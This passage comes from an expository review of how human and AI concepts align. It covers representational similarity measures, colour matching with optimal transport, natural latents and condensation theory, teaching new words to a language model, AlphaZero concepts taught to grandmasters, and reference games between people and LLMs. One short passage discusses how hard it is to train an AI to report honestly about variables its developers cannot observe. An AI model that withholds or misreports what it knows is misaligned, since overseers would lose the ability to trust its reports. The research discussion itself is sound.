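| 10 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.81 |

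The agent's overlap with the language models is lower than this in every row, so it is no evidence that they share anything beyond a sensitivity to which words a sentence contains. Neither of the study's controls addresses this explanation. Random vectors carry no information about the words, and shuffling the sentences breaks the connection with them, so two encoders that only count words would easily pass both tests.

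Synonyms offer a better test of meaning. "Go to the red ball" and "move towards the red ball" require the same behaviour, and the vocabulary has no third phrase for it. If both the agent and a language model placed synonyms closest together, they would share a nearest neighbour for at least the 36 sentences that use either phrase, a third of the total. The highest figure for k = 1 is 0.07, so at least one of the two does not consistently place synonyms closest together.

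A simple control would show how much of the overlap comes from learning to act. Milano and Nolfi could run the same comparison with an untrained copy of the agent's sentence network that has a different random vector for each word, or with an encoder that counts words. If LLaMA's overlap with the untrained copy is also about 0.70, training the agent to act has added nothing this measure can detect. A much lower overlap would be evidence for their conclusion.

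### Similar structure with swapped labels

Two systems can get a perfect score and still disagree about what every word refers to. Suppose robot D arranges the four utensils exactly as robot A does, but swaps the words "fork" and "bowl", and the words "spoon" and "ladle". An experimenter who has access only to the words asks how similar "fork" is to "spoon". A compares a fork with a spoon, while D compares a bowl with a ladle, and both similarities are 0.8. The other five pairs match too, so every measure above gives A and D a perfect score, even though they disagree about every word, as the agents with opposite codes do.

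This happens because the arrangement is symmetric, so reversing the order of the utensils leaves all the similarities unchanged. Philosophers have long had the same worry about colour, wondering whether one person's experience of red could be another's experience of green. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried to match two groups' colours without labels.

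Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, starts with one table of dissimilarities for each group, D and D′. It then looks for the table of matches Γ that minimises

Σ_ijkl (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

Γ_ik can be read as the probability that colour i in the first group corresponds to colour k in the second. The sum is small when pairs of colours in one group are matched with pairs that are equally far apart in the other. The researchers use the colours' names only afterwards, to count how many matches are right. For the utensils, the correct matching and the reversed one would both give a sum of zero, so the method could find the correct one only by chance.

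With 93 colours, the method could match groups of people with typical colour vision to each other, but not to people with colour blindness. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment...*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) also applied it to language models. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the colours as computer colour codes and asked them to rate how different each pair was from 0 to 7. They also included RGB and LAB, two standard formulas for the distance between colours. Guessing would match about 1% of the colours.

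| Compared with 426 people with typical colour vision | Correlation ρ | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| 257 people with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and LAB have similar correlations, but only GPT-4's colours can be matched individually. The high matching rate also suggests that most swaps of colours would noticeably change the similarities people perceive between them. If exchanging reds and greens left all the similarities nearly unchanged, the method would often have exchanged them. As with the ratings of sensorimotor words, GPT-4 may have learned from text how people judge colours, so the result describes its answers and may not apply to its internal vectors, which the researchers couldn't examine.

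How well matching works without labels depends on the concepts involved. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched images to words without paired examples. The method classified 51% of the images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. Koepke's team objects that such results come from small sets of categories and don't extend to realistic data.

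In *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023*, Kawakita's group says that matching structures are necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experience. A similar limit applies to concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measures behind the convergence claim can't determine what a representation is about. For instance, a state that responds to safe plates and to the shiny contaminated one might represent cleanliness and sometimes be wrong, or represent shininess and always be right. Its similarities to other states would be the same either way. Robot D's mistake is much easier to find, because it hands a bowl to anyone who asks for a fork.

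## Which concepts can be translated between two systems

Swapping robot D's labels back makes its concepts match robot A's, but relabelling can't give the original kitchen robot a concept of germs, because it has no variable for them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another agent's world model. They start from Quine's worry that two models can make identical predictions and have nothing else in common, and they identify a class of concepts for which that can't happen.

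### Two chunks of gas

Alice and Bob each have a model of a gas in a sealed container at a steady temperature. X₁ and X₂ are the positions and speeds of the molecules in two chunks of the gas, some distance apart. Anyone who doesn't know the temperature can learn a lot about X₂ from X₁, because fast molecules in one chunk suggest fast molecules in the other. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but they may explain the connection with different hidden variables, Λ_A and Λ_B.

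A hidden variable *mediates* between the chunks if, once you know it, one chunk tells you nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

It is *redundant* if you can work it out from either chunk alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* has both properties. Temperature comes very close, but similar variables can lack one property or the other.

| Variable | Mediates | Redundant |
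|---|---|---|
| Temperature | yes | yes |
| Whether the temperature is above 20°C | no | yes |
| Temperature, plus the position of one molecule in the left chunk | yes | no |

If we know only that the gas is above 20°C, the chunks are still connected, because fast molecules in one suggest that both are at 90°C rather than 30°C. The variable in the last row explains the connection, but nobody can determine the molecule's position from the right chunk.

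### Why natural latents translate

Suppose Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's mediates. Fixing the value of Bob's variable makes the two chunks independent. Alice can still compute her variable from either chunk alone, and the two answers always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, just as two separately thrown dice can always match only if both land on the same face every time. So fixing Bob's variable also fixes Alice's, which means hers is a function of his.

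If Bob uses the variable in the last row of the table, he can recover Alice's temperature by ignoring the molecule, but Alice can't recover Bob's variable from hers because she has no record of the molecule. Recovery is guaranteed in both directions only if Bob's variable is also a natural latent.

The proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's variable, so "above 20°C" translates too, though it explains less. But if Alice wants a variable that explains the whole connection and translates no matter which mediator Bob uses, it has to be redundant. Bob could memorise the whole left chunk. That counts as a mediator, because someone who already knows the left chunk learns nothing more about the right one by looking at the left again. Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's, so she must be able to read it from the left chunk. Bob could equally have memorised the right chunk, so she must be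 able to read it from there too. A variable that isn't redundant may still translate for some Bobs, but Alice has no guarantee that it will.

Real variables meet these conditions only approximately. Let ε_med be the number of bits of connection that Bob's variable leaves unexplained, and ε_red the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

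H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

so small errors in the conditions produce only a small uncertainty in the translation.

### Two batches of 1,000 flips

The worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes the median of each batch, which is the side that came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since someone who knows it learns nothing about the second batch from the first. The median is nearly redundant because it is usually the same in both batches.

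They usually differ only if the bias is close to 0.5. A batch of 1,000 flips estimates the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt for biases between roughly 0.47 and 0.53, which is 6% of the range from 0 to 1. The uncertainty is about one bit for those biases, or about 0.06 bits averaged over the whole range. The exact figure is 0.058.

With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, by the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing. Carol can compute that median exactly from the first batch, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

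### How often such variables exist

An exact natural latent exists only if you can learn the same fact from each part of the world and the parts have nothing else in common. These conditions are strict, and Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to meet them only approximately. Whether a fact qualifies also depends on how you divide up the world. A single roll of a die gives very little evidence about whether the die is loaded, but 500 rolls give a lot. The die's bias is therefore close to a natural latent for two batches of 500 rolls, but far from one for two single rolls. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division.

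Their earlier work used a looser definition, which allowed the variable some randomness of its own and gave weaker guarantees. When they announced the new paper, they also reported a proof that a strict variable exists whenever a looser one does. They later withdrew the proof because of a fatal flaw, and they list the problem as open.

*An Ontology of Representations*, a LessWrong post, accepts the mathematics but disputes the larger hope that such variables generally exist in the world. It argues that even temperature is a doubtful case, because it is the average energy of motion in an ideal gas but something quite different in a solid or in radiation. This makes it less likely that every use of the word "temperature" refers to one variable, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which only requires two chunks of the same gas to give the same temperature.

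### Would "clean" or "fair" qualify?

Suppose the person's concept of "clean" means no germs, and X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the left and right halves of a plate. Bacteria wouldn't be visible in either photograph, so "clean" isn't redundant and the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

Suppose we use laboratory swabs instead of photographs. If a dirty cloth has spread bacteria evenly over the plate, either swab alone will reveal them, so "clean" is redundant across the two swabs. That is enough for translation, even though "clean" doesn't explain the whole connection, since the swabs also agree about the number and kind of bacteria. A robot that predicted pairs of swabs exactly as the person does, and had a variable that explained why they match, would have enough information to work out whether a plate is clean in her sense. This replaces a hard question about the robot's concepts with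 an easier one about its predictions. The original robot fails this easier test because it learned only from photographs and has no basis for expecting two swabs to match.

The theorem covers "equal" but probably not "fair". Suppose two children share a litre of juice. The amount in one glass determines the amount in the other, so anyone can tell from either glass whether the shares are equal. But an adult who calls the split fair may mean that the thirstier child got more, or that the child who poured chose last, and the glasses don't show that. The children's reactions don't show whether the split was fair either, because a child may well complain about a fair split.

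A comment on the online version of *Natural Latents* points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining. An AI may still learn concepts of these things, but without this guarantee.

Developers also have trouble training an AI to honestly report a variable they can't observe, even if that variable exists inside the AI. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2026)* gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser measurements to a human operator. The operator and the AI receive the same data, but the AI may be much better at inferring the size and shape of the objects being measured. If the developers can't observe those sizes and shapes, the training objective can't depend directly on them, so honest reports are difficult to reward.

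### When the predictions differ slightly

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always small differences between the two agents' predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same research programme, gives a counterexample.

Alice and Bob disagree about a cable that takes in a million bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input. Bob is almost certain that the cable is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is tiny for a system of two million bits. But Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty, because he thinks the two ends have nothing in common.

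Several readers replied that this is how it should be, because Alice and Bob expect completely different things from the cable and a single test would settle which of them is right. They seem right, which suggests that the divergence is a poor measure of how similar two world models are. A person and an AI with broadly similar experience may never differ in this way. Still, the counterexample shows that an AI's variables need not roughly determine ours just because it predicts some part of the world only slightly better than people do. According to a reply under *Natural Latents*, a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs avoids the problem.

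### Which word names which variable

Even if Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, the function itself may be unknown. For example, if Bob uses "hot" to mean cold and "cold" to mean hot, his variable still determines Alice's perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should use words for natural latents, but acknowledge that the agents would still have to learn which word refers to which variable. In reply to a question about applications, one of them wrote that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused".

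In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a translation *sound* if a sentence and its translation are true of the same objects. Translating "red" into Latin as *rubrum* is sound, but translating it as *unum*, "one", is not. By this definition, too, the robot's "clean" translates as "spotless".

Checking a translation on every possible input is impractical, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. Barbiero and colleagues show that far fewer checks are enough if a small set of concepts contains everything relevant to the task. A tester could then check each combination of concepts instead of each image. But she would first need the right concepts. If two systems disagreed only about germs, a list that left out germs would miss the disagreement.

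*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* shows that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing sufficiently diverse classes of observations, without assuming what kind of concepts they are. Plates from one well-run kitchen probably aren't diverse enough for a learner to distinguish dirt from germs, because the two nearly always disappear together.

### Condensation

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns one variable that every part of the world shares, but a world model has many variables, and most of them concern only a few things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole collections of concepts.

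In a review called *Condensation*, Abram Demski explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. A fact that helps to answer two questions should therefore have its own notebook with both tags. If it were written in two separate notebooks, a clerk who was asked both questions would have to fetch it twice.

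*Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives an example in which a coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen independently, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch under three ways of filing this information.

| Question | Minimum possible | Each word stored whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
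|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Filing the topic under all three words is the only method that always reaches the minimum, because it stores the topic once and correctly records which words the topic is about.

Eisenstat proved that if two collections both reach the minimum for every question, their concepts must correspond in groups. Each group consists of a concept and every concept that applies more widely, and each group determines its counterpart in the other collection. An approximate version covers collections that come close to the minimum. *A Summary of Condensation* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

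Demski points out that some data have no arrangement that comes close to the minimum. The theory also leaves out how much computation the clerks need, and its rule for fetching notebooks is rather artificial. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat says he would like less artificial examples than his current ones, which include observations that are each the sum of two loaded dice. His strictest conditions suit concepts of clearly different sizes, but they don't fit a tree and its branches well, because looking at the branches also reveals much of the tree's shape.

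He also considers a random walk, a path that moves up or down at random with each step. If two people divide the same walk into stretches at different points, no stretch in one description will correspond exactly to a stretch in the other. But a few variables from one description together largely determine each variable in the other. Translation between people and AI systems may work similarly, with one concept on one side corresponding to a combination of several on the other.

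The experimental evidence is thin. *Elementary Condensation* scores features taken from small language models, including GPT-2. In artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which describes each internal state with a few active features, got 86% of the way to the ideal score. It did worse than a simpler method when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because it split the concept into many yes-or-no features. These results show the score can rank methods sensibly. The post doesn't test whether two collections of features with good scores contain the same concepts, which is the claim that matters for translation. It suggests testing this by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing them.

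### A new word for a concept

All these theorems compare agents that already predict the same things, but in practice one side often lacks the concept. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk on communication between people and AI, Kim (2023) gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, a slow-growing affection, never romantic, somewhere between liking and love. She says that to explain it properly, she would have to explain a lot about Korean culture. She expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, since machines have no families and share few of our basic concerns.

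People who need a concept often invent a word for it, such as "doomscrolling". Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, do this with a language model:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, with its own vector, and freeze everything else in the model.
2. Collect questions that end with a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word. Pair each with a response that shows the concept and with the model's usual response.
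3. Adjust the new word's vector until the model favours the responses that show the concept.
4. Ask the model what the new word means.
5. Replace the new word in the request with the model's description, and see whether the description produces the same behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues call this step *plug-in evaluation*.

The model never sees a definition of the word, so it has to infer the meaning from how the word changes its answers, much as the fine-tuned GPT-4o did when it called itself a risk-taker.

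They taught Google's Gemma-3-4B seven such words, using 2,100 training examples for each, and tested it on 100 new questions. The table shows how far each form of request moved the model from its usual behaviour (0%) to the behaviour in the training examples (100%).

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
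| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, with one clear exception. To produce them, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into a description. Gemini may sometimes have described how Gemma wrote rather than what it said about the word, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect happened with "like".

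Plug-in evaluation shows that a description works on a model, but not that a person would understand it. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". They first took this for a failure, but when they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this style, it listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because both models treat it as a request for brevity, but people don't.

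The description for wrong answers has a similar problem. It is a request for incomplete sentences, misspellings and random strings of characters. A model that follows it will certainly give wrong answers, but a person who read it would learn the concept of gibberish, which doesn't include a confident answer with the wrong date. Experimenters could test whether a description conveys the concept to people by asking volunteers to use it to pick out the responses that fit.

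People already have words for all seven concepts in the table. A further experiment used a concept they have no word for, which covers responses that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference response is. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when asked with a new word, compared with 28% when its instructions contained five examples instead. So a new word can convey a concept that is hard to teach by example, at least from one model to another. Hewitt says in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody yet knows when a model will be able to explain what such a word means.

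### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to teach four chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, without examples of human play. Chess suits this kind of experiment because it has clear winners, reliable ratings and experts whose learning researchers can measure.

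According to Kim, the team looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activations. When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches a tree of possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that was consistently stronger along the chosen line of play than along the rejected ones, and treated each such direction as a candidate concept. Then they removed most of the candidates in two ways:

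- To be teachable, a concept had to help another program. The researchers trained a student program to imitate AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept strongly, then tested it on new positions. Kim says this filtering removed 96% of the candidates.
- To be new, a concept had to be easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. The researchers also used only positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, both already stronger than any person, chose different moves.

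Schut, a strong player herself, checked the survivors by hand.

The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions. Next they saw what AlphaZero would have played in those positions, with no explanation. Finally they chose moves in positions they hadn't seen. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, some by a lot, though there were some concepts that none of them learned. Kim finds the improvement remarkable because coaches can spend months or years teaching players at this level one new idea.

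In one of the positions, the grandmaster followed the usual opening principles and brought out a bishop to help control the centre. AlphaZero put its bishop on a different square and then gave up its queen, usually counted as nine points, for a bishop and a knight, which together count as six. People sometimes sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but AlphaZero did it to gain a lasting positional advantage and provoke weaknesses in Black's position. The grandmasters could follow the idea afterwards and called it clever.

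Four players are a very small sample, and their scores could also have risen because of practice or because the final positions were easier. Even if the grandmasters learned from the examples, choosing AlphaZero's move in new positions doesn't prove that they grouped positions as AlphaZero does. They saw only its moves and had to come up with the reasons themselves. One of them might have concluded that the sacrifice works when Black's king is exposed, while AlphaZero was responding to something else those positions had in common. To tell these apart, the researchers would need positions where the two ideas lead to different moves.

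## How conversation brings two world models into line

The grandmasters could see AlphaZero's moves but couldn't ask what the moves were for. In conversation, someone who is unsure what a word means can ask, and the answer may change how one or both speakers think about the situation. Psychologists disagree about how much of this adjustment is automatic and how much depends on reasoning about the other person. Researchers have recently paired people with language models to find out whether it also happens between them.

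### Three accounts of human dialogue

Hearing a word primes it, which makes it easier for the listener to retrieve, so speakers pick up each other's words and sentence patterns without deciding to. In their influential paper *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004), the psychologists Pickering and Garrod argue that this linguistic alignment spreads to the speakers' *situation models*. A situation model is the part of a world model that covers whatever people are talking about, including who is involved, where and when it happens, what causes what, and what people intend.

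*Mechanisms of alignment* (Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod, 2022) cites an experiment in which pairs of people described their positions in a maze. A maze can be described as a grid or as a set of lines. By repeating each other's wording, partners settled on one scheme, and so came to think of the maze in the same way. This argument depends on the assumption that a word brings similar ideas to mind in both speakers. That assumption is reasonable for people who share a culture but less so for a person and a machine, as the kitchen robot's use of "clean" shows.

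The psychologist Herbert Clark gives a larger role to reasoning about the other person. *Common ground* is the knowledge that people in a conversation mutually assume they share, and Clark argues that they build it deliberately. One speaker proposes a description, and both look for evidence that the other has understood. Clark calls this process "grounding", a different sense of the word from linking a symbol to the world. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who settled on "scary rodent" for an oddly shaped basket. Clark and Susan Brennan call such a temporary agreement about how to see something a *conceptual pact*. Partners put in only as much joint effort as their purpose requires, so air traffic controllers check each other's understanding more carefully than strangers chatting in a queue.

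Clark and Michael Schober found that people who overheard a conversation were worse than the person taking part at picking out the objects being discussed. Priming doesn't easily explain this, because both the overhearers and the participant heard the same words. The overhearers couldn't ask questions or show that they were confused.

Several psychologists raised related objections to the automatic account. Brennan and Metzing (2004) argued that it ignores how flexibly people adjust to a particular partner. Branigan, in *Full alignment of some but not all representations in dialogue*, accepted that speakers align fully on language, but thought they could align only partly on the situation, because they learn about each other's situation models indirectly, through language. Pickering and Garrod, in *The interactive-alignment model*, maintained that modelling the other person plays a minimal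 role. The version in *Mechanisms of alignment* seems closer to Clark's. In it, speakers constantly check whether they are aligned and signal the result with remarks such as "mhm" or "huh?". Gandolfi and colleagues also expect people to need more negotiation over an abstract concept such as freedom than over a lamp they can both see.

The neuroscientist Arjen Stolk and colleagues think that partners gradually build a joint framework for interpreting each other over a whole conversation, which lets them use words in ways an outsider wouldn't understand. If so, counting the words two speakers share misses much of what they have in common, and researchers should measure the speakers' concepts directly.

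### Does talking make people's concepts more alike?

In *Fine-tuning conceptual structure of referents through coordinated interaction*, Poncelet-Romaneli, Glasman and colleagues tried to do this with tangrams, abstract figures that are built from simple shapes and vaguely resemble people or animals. Each participant rated how similar every pair of 12 figures looked. Partners then talked over an audio link, taking turns to describe the order of six figures until the other could reproduce it. After 24 rounds, they agreed on a one-word label for each figure and then rated the figures' similarity again. The table shows the average correlation between two people's ratings.

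| | Before talking | After talking |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| People who had talked to different partners | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The researchers report that partners judged the figures more similarly than other participants did after the conversation, but not before. Everyone's ratings, including partners', became less alike, perhaps because each pair found its own way of seeing the figures, but partners' ratings diverged less. The gap between the groups grew only from 0.03 to 0.07, and the study was exploratory, with fewer than 20 pairs.

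In another test, participants heard a label, saw a figure and pressed a button to say whether the two matched. Partners' reaction times to the tangrams correlated at 0.28, compared with 0.10 for people who hadn't talked to each other. Hearing the same words may explain much of the partners' similarity, because partners heard the labels they had agreed on, while other pairs of participants had different labels. The researchers corrected for some differences between labels, such as length. For drawings of ordinary objects, which presumably had the same names for everyone, the correlation was about 0.25 whether or not two people had talked.

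Words may also shape concepts before any conversation starts. Mukherjee, Suresh and colleagues, in *The role of shared labels and shared experiences in representational alignment*, simulated this with neural networks and varied how similar the networks' sets of images were. Networks that had seen more similar images had more similar representations. Teaching the networks category names made their representations even more similar, and made the similarity of the images matter much less.

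Labels have a related effect on people. *Mind Melds* reports experiments in which participants sorted unfamiliar shapes from two categories that already looked different. Some participants had earlier heard a nonsense word with each shape. The words added no information about the categories beyond what participants could see, but those who heard them still represented the shapes more categorically.

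Labels pull concepts together when everyone hears the same word for the same things. The two agents with opposite codes don't meet this condition, because they used the same signals for different lights. The person and the kitchen robot partly meet it. They agree on the label for most plates, so their concepts should move closer together on those plates, but not on the shiny contaminated one.

### Describing baskets to a language model

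Zeng and colleagues tested whether a person can build common ground with a large vision-language model (LVLM), a language model that also takes images. One partner, the director, saw 12 baskets in a set order and described them in a text chat. The other, the matcher, saw the same baskets plus four extra ones and had to pick out the director's 12 and put them in the same order. Either partner could ask questions. Each pair did four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each time. The AI partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off so it would reply quickly.

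| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| Person | AI | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| AI | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |

Only the human pairs improved. They used about 75 fewer words with each round, and more than half the words in a description came from their previous description of the same basket. The AI pairs used about three times as many words as the human pairs in round 1 and didn't use fewer in later rounds.

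A person who had placed a basket usually wrote something like "got it", while an AI matcher typically repeated the director's whole description. This repetition is linguistic alignment, and it is little evidence of which basket the matcher has identified. AI matchers sometimes placed the wrong basket even after asking a question and getting a suitable answer. They also sometimes placed the right basket after the director had described the wrong one.

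Accuracy fell fastest when an AI directed a person. The AI director kept adding new words to descriptions, and it sometimes took the baskets in the wrong order. Some human matchers asked for clarification at first, then seemed to realise it wasn't helping and gave up.

### Conventions between copies of a model

A similar experiment had a very different result for pairs of AI models. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used ten tangrams and OpenAI's GPT-5. One partner described a figure in a single message, and the other tried to pick it from the grid. Both then saw the correct figure and the matcher's choice, and swapped roles. Each figure came up five times over 50 turns.

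| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy by the end | Words per description by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

The two copies of GPT-5 began about as badly as the mixed pairs, so they didn't simply understand each other from the start. They learned which descriptions worked and kept using them, but hardly shortened them.

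Several differences between the studies could explain why AI pairs improved in one and got worse in the other. GPT-5 could reason briefly before answering and learned the result after every turn, while the AI directors in the basket study had to keep 12 baskets in order without reasoning. When Zeng and colleagues also ran their task with reasoning turned on, two copies of GPT-5.2 scored between 83% and 100% in every round, although they ran each setting no more than twice. They saw no evidence of common ground because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but it had little room to rise. Much of the decline in the main experiment may therefore reflect trouble keeping track of the baskets rather than an inability to form conventions.

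Mixed pairs did poorly in the tangram game, but bookkeeping doesn't explain this because the director had only one figure to describe. People and GPT-5 described the figures differently. A second model classified 68% of descriptions in human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater", but only 5% of those in AI pairs. Most descriptions in AI pairs listed triangles and diamonds or mixed such lists with analogies. When a person was the matcher, GPT-5 reused its successful descriptions no more often than its unsuccessful ones.

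Jones and colleagues therefore instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its descriptions became similar in length and style to those in human pairs, and it began reusing ones that had worked. Mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but remained well below human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 playing together with the same instructions did very well.

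The researchers conclude that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair rather than an individual, since partners need compatible ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. The basket study offers some support. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with a Gemini or Claude model, accuracy in the last round ranged from 8% to 63%, again in only one or two runs. Experimenters could test the idea by having people and models rate how similar the tangrams are before they play, as Poncelet-Romaneli and colleagues did, and checking whether partners with similar ratings succeed more often.

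Even if the explanation is right, the gap may not be permanent. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment in which Vaduguru and colleagues trained a model to communicate successfully and keep its messages short. The model then formed conventions with human listeners. The models in the basket and tangram studies are also about a year old.

People adapt to AI partners too. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, had 20 people play a game in which two partners write a word at the same time each round and try to match in as few rounds as possible. Successful games took an average of 8.4 rounds with GPT-4o and 6.4 with another person. People playing with GPT-4o chose words less closely related to their partner's previous word, perhaps because they noticed that it was choosing words close to theirs and relied on it to reach a match. Telling them that their partner was an AI,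 truthfully or not, made no significant difference, so they seem to have been reacting to how GPT-4o played.

### Inventing a language with a machine

Kouwenhoven (2025), in *Collaborative meaning-making*, found more success with mixed pairs. Players learned invented words, such as "watopo", for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number, with three possibilities for each. The original words had no pattern. Players then took turns naming a picture for their partner to pick out from four. They were free to change the words, so each pair's vocabulary could evolve.

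Fifteen pairs were made up of two people, 15 of one person and Meta's Llama-3 70B, and 15 of two Llama models. Human pairs improved from 52% correct in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Mixed pairs reached 66%, the lowest final score of the three groups but well above the 25% expected from guessing. Pairs of Llama models improved little after the first round.

Pairs of Llama models evolved vocabularies with longer words than human pairs did, and they often used one word for several pictures, so only 62% of their labels were distinct, compared with 84% for human pairs. The vocabularies of mixed human-model pairs were closer to those of human pairs in word length and number of distinct labels. Kouwenhoven takes this as a sign that the model was the more flexible partner. The resemblance could also come partly from the person having produced half the labels.

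The mixed pairs also had an easier task than the pairs in the tangram game. Llama received a short list of each picture's shape, colour and number instead of the picture itself, so the experimenter had already chosen the features. The pair only had to agree on which word went with which combination. Partners in the tangram game also had to agree on how to see each figure, for example as an ice skater or as a diamond on top of two triangles. The results fit the view that a person and a language model can agree on labels for distinctions they already share, but have more difficulty when they must first find the distinctions.

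### Two robots in one house

Partners can also lack common ground because they have been in different rooms. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) studied two AI agents in a simulated house, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, each controlled by a language model. They had household tasks such as moving objects to a shelf, and only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on things. Each agent kept a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it had found, and could learn what the other had found only through messages.

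Let V₀ and V₁ be the sets of things the two agents have seen. An agent's belief set, B₀ or B₁, also includes everything that its partner has mentioned to it. The researchers measure overlap by dividing the number of things in both sets by the number in either:

observation overlap = |V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|

belief overlap = |B₀ ∩ B₁| / |B₀ ∪ B₁|

If belief overlap is higher than observation overlap, the messages have brought the agents' world models closer together. Suppose the robot has seen a counter, a kettle and a lamp, and the humanoid has seen the counter and a sofa. Their observation overlap is 1/4. If the robot mentions the kettle, belief overlap rises to 2/4. If it instead mentions a toaster that neither has seen, the formula adds the toaster to the humanoid's beliefs, and belief overlap falls to 1/5.

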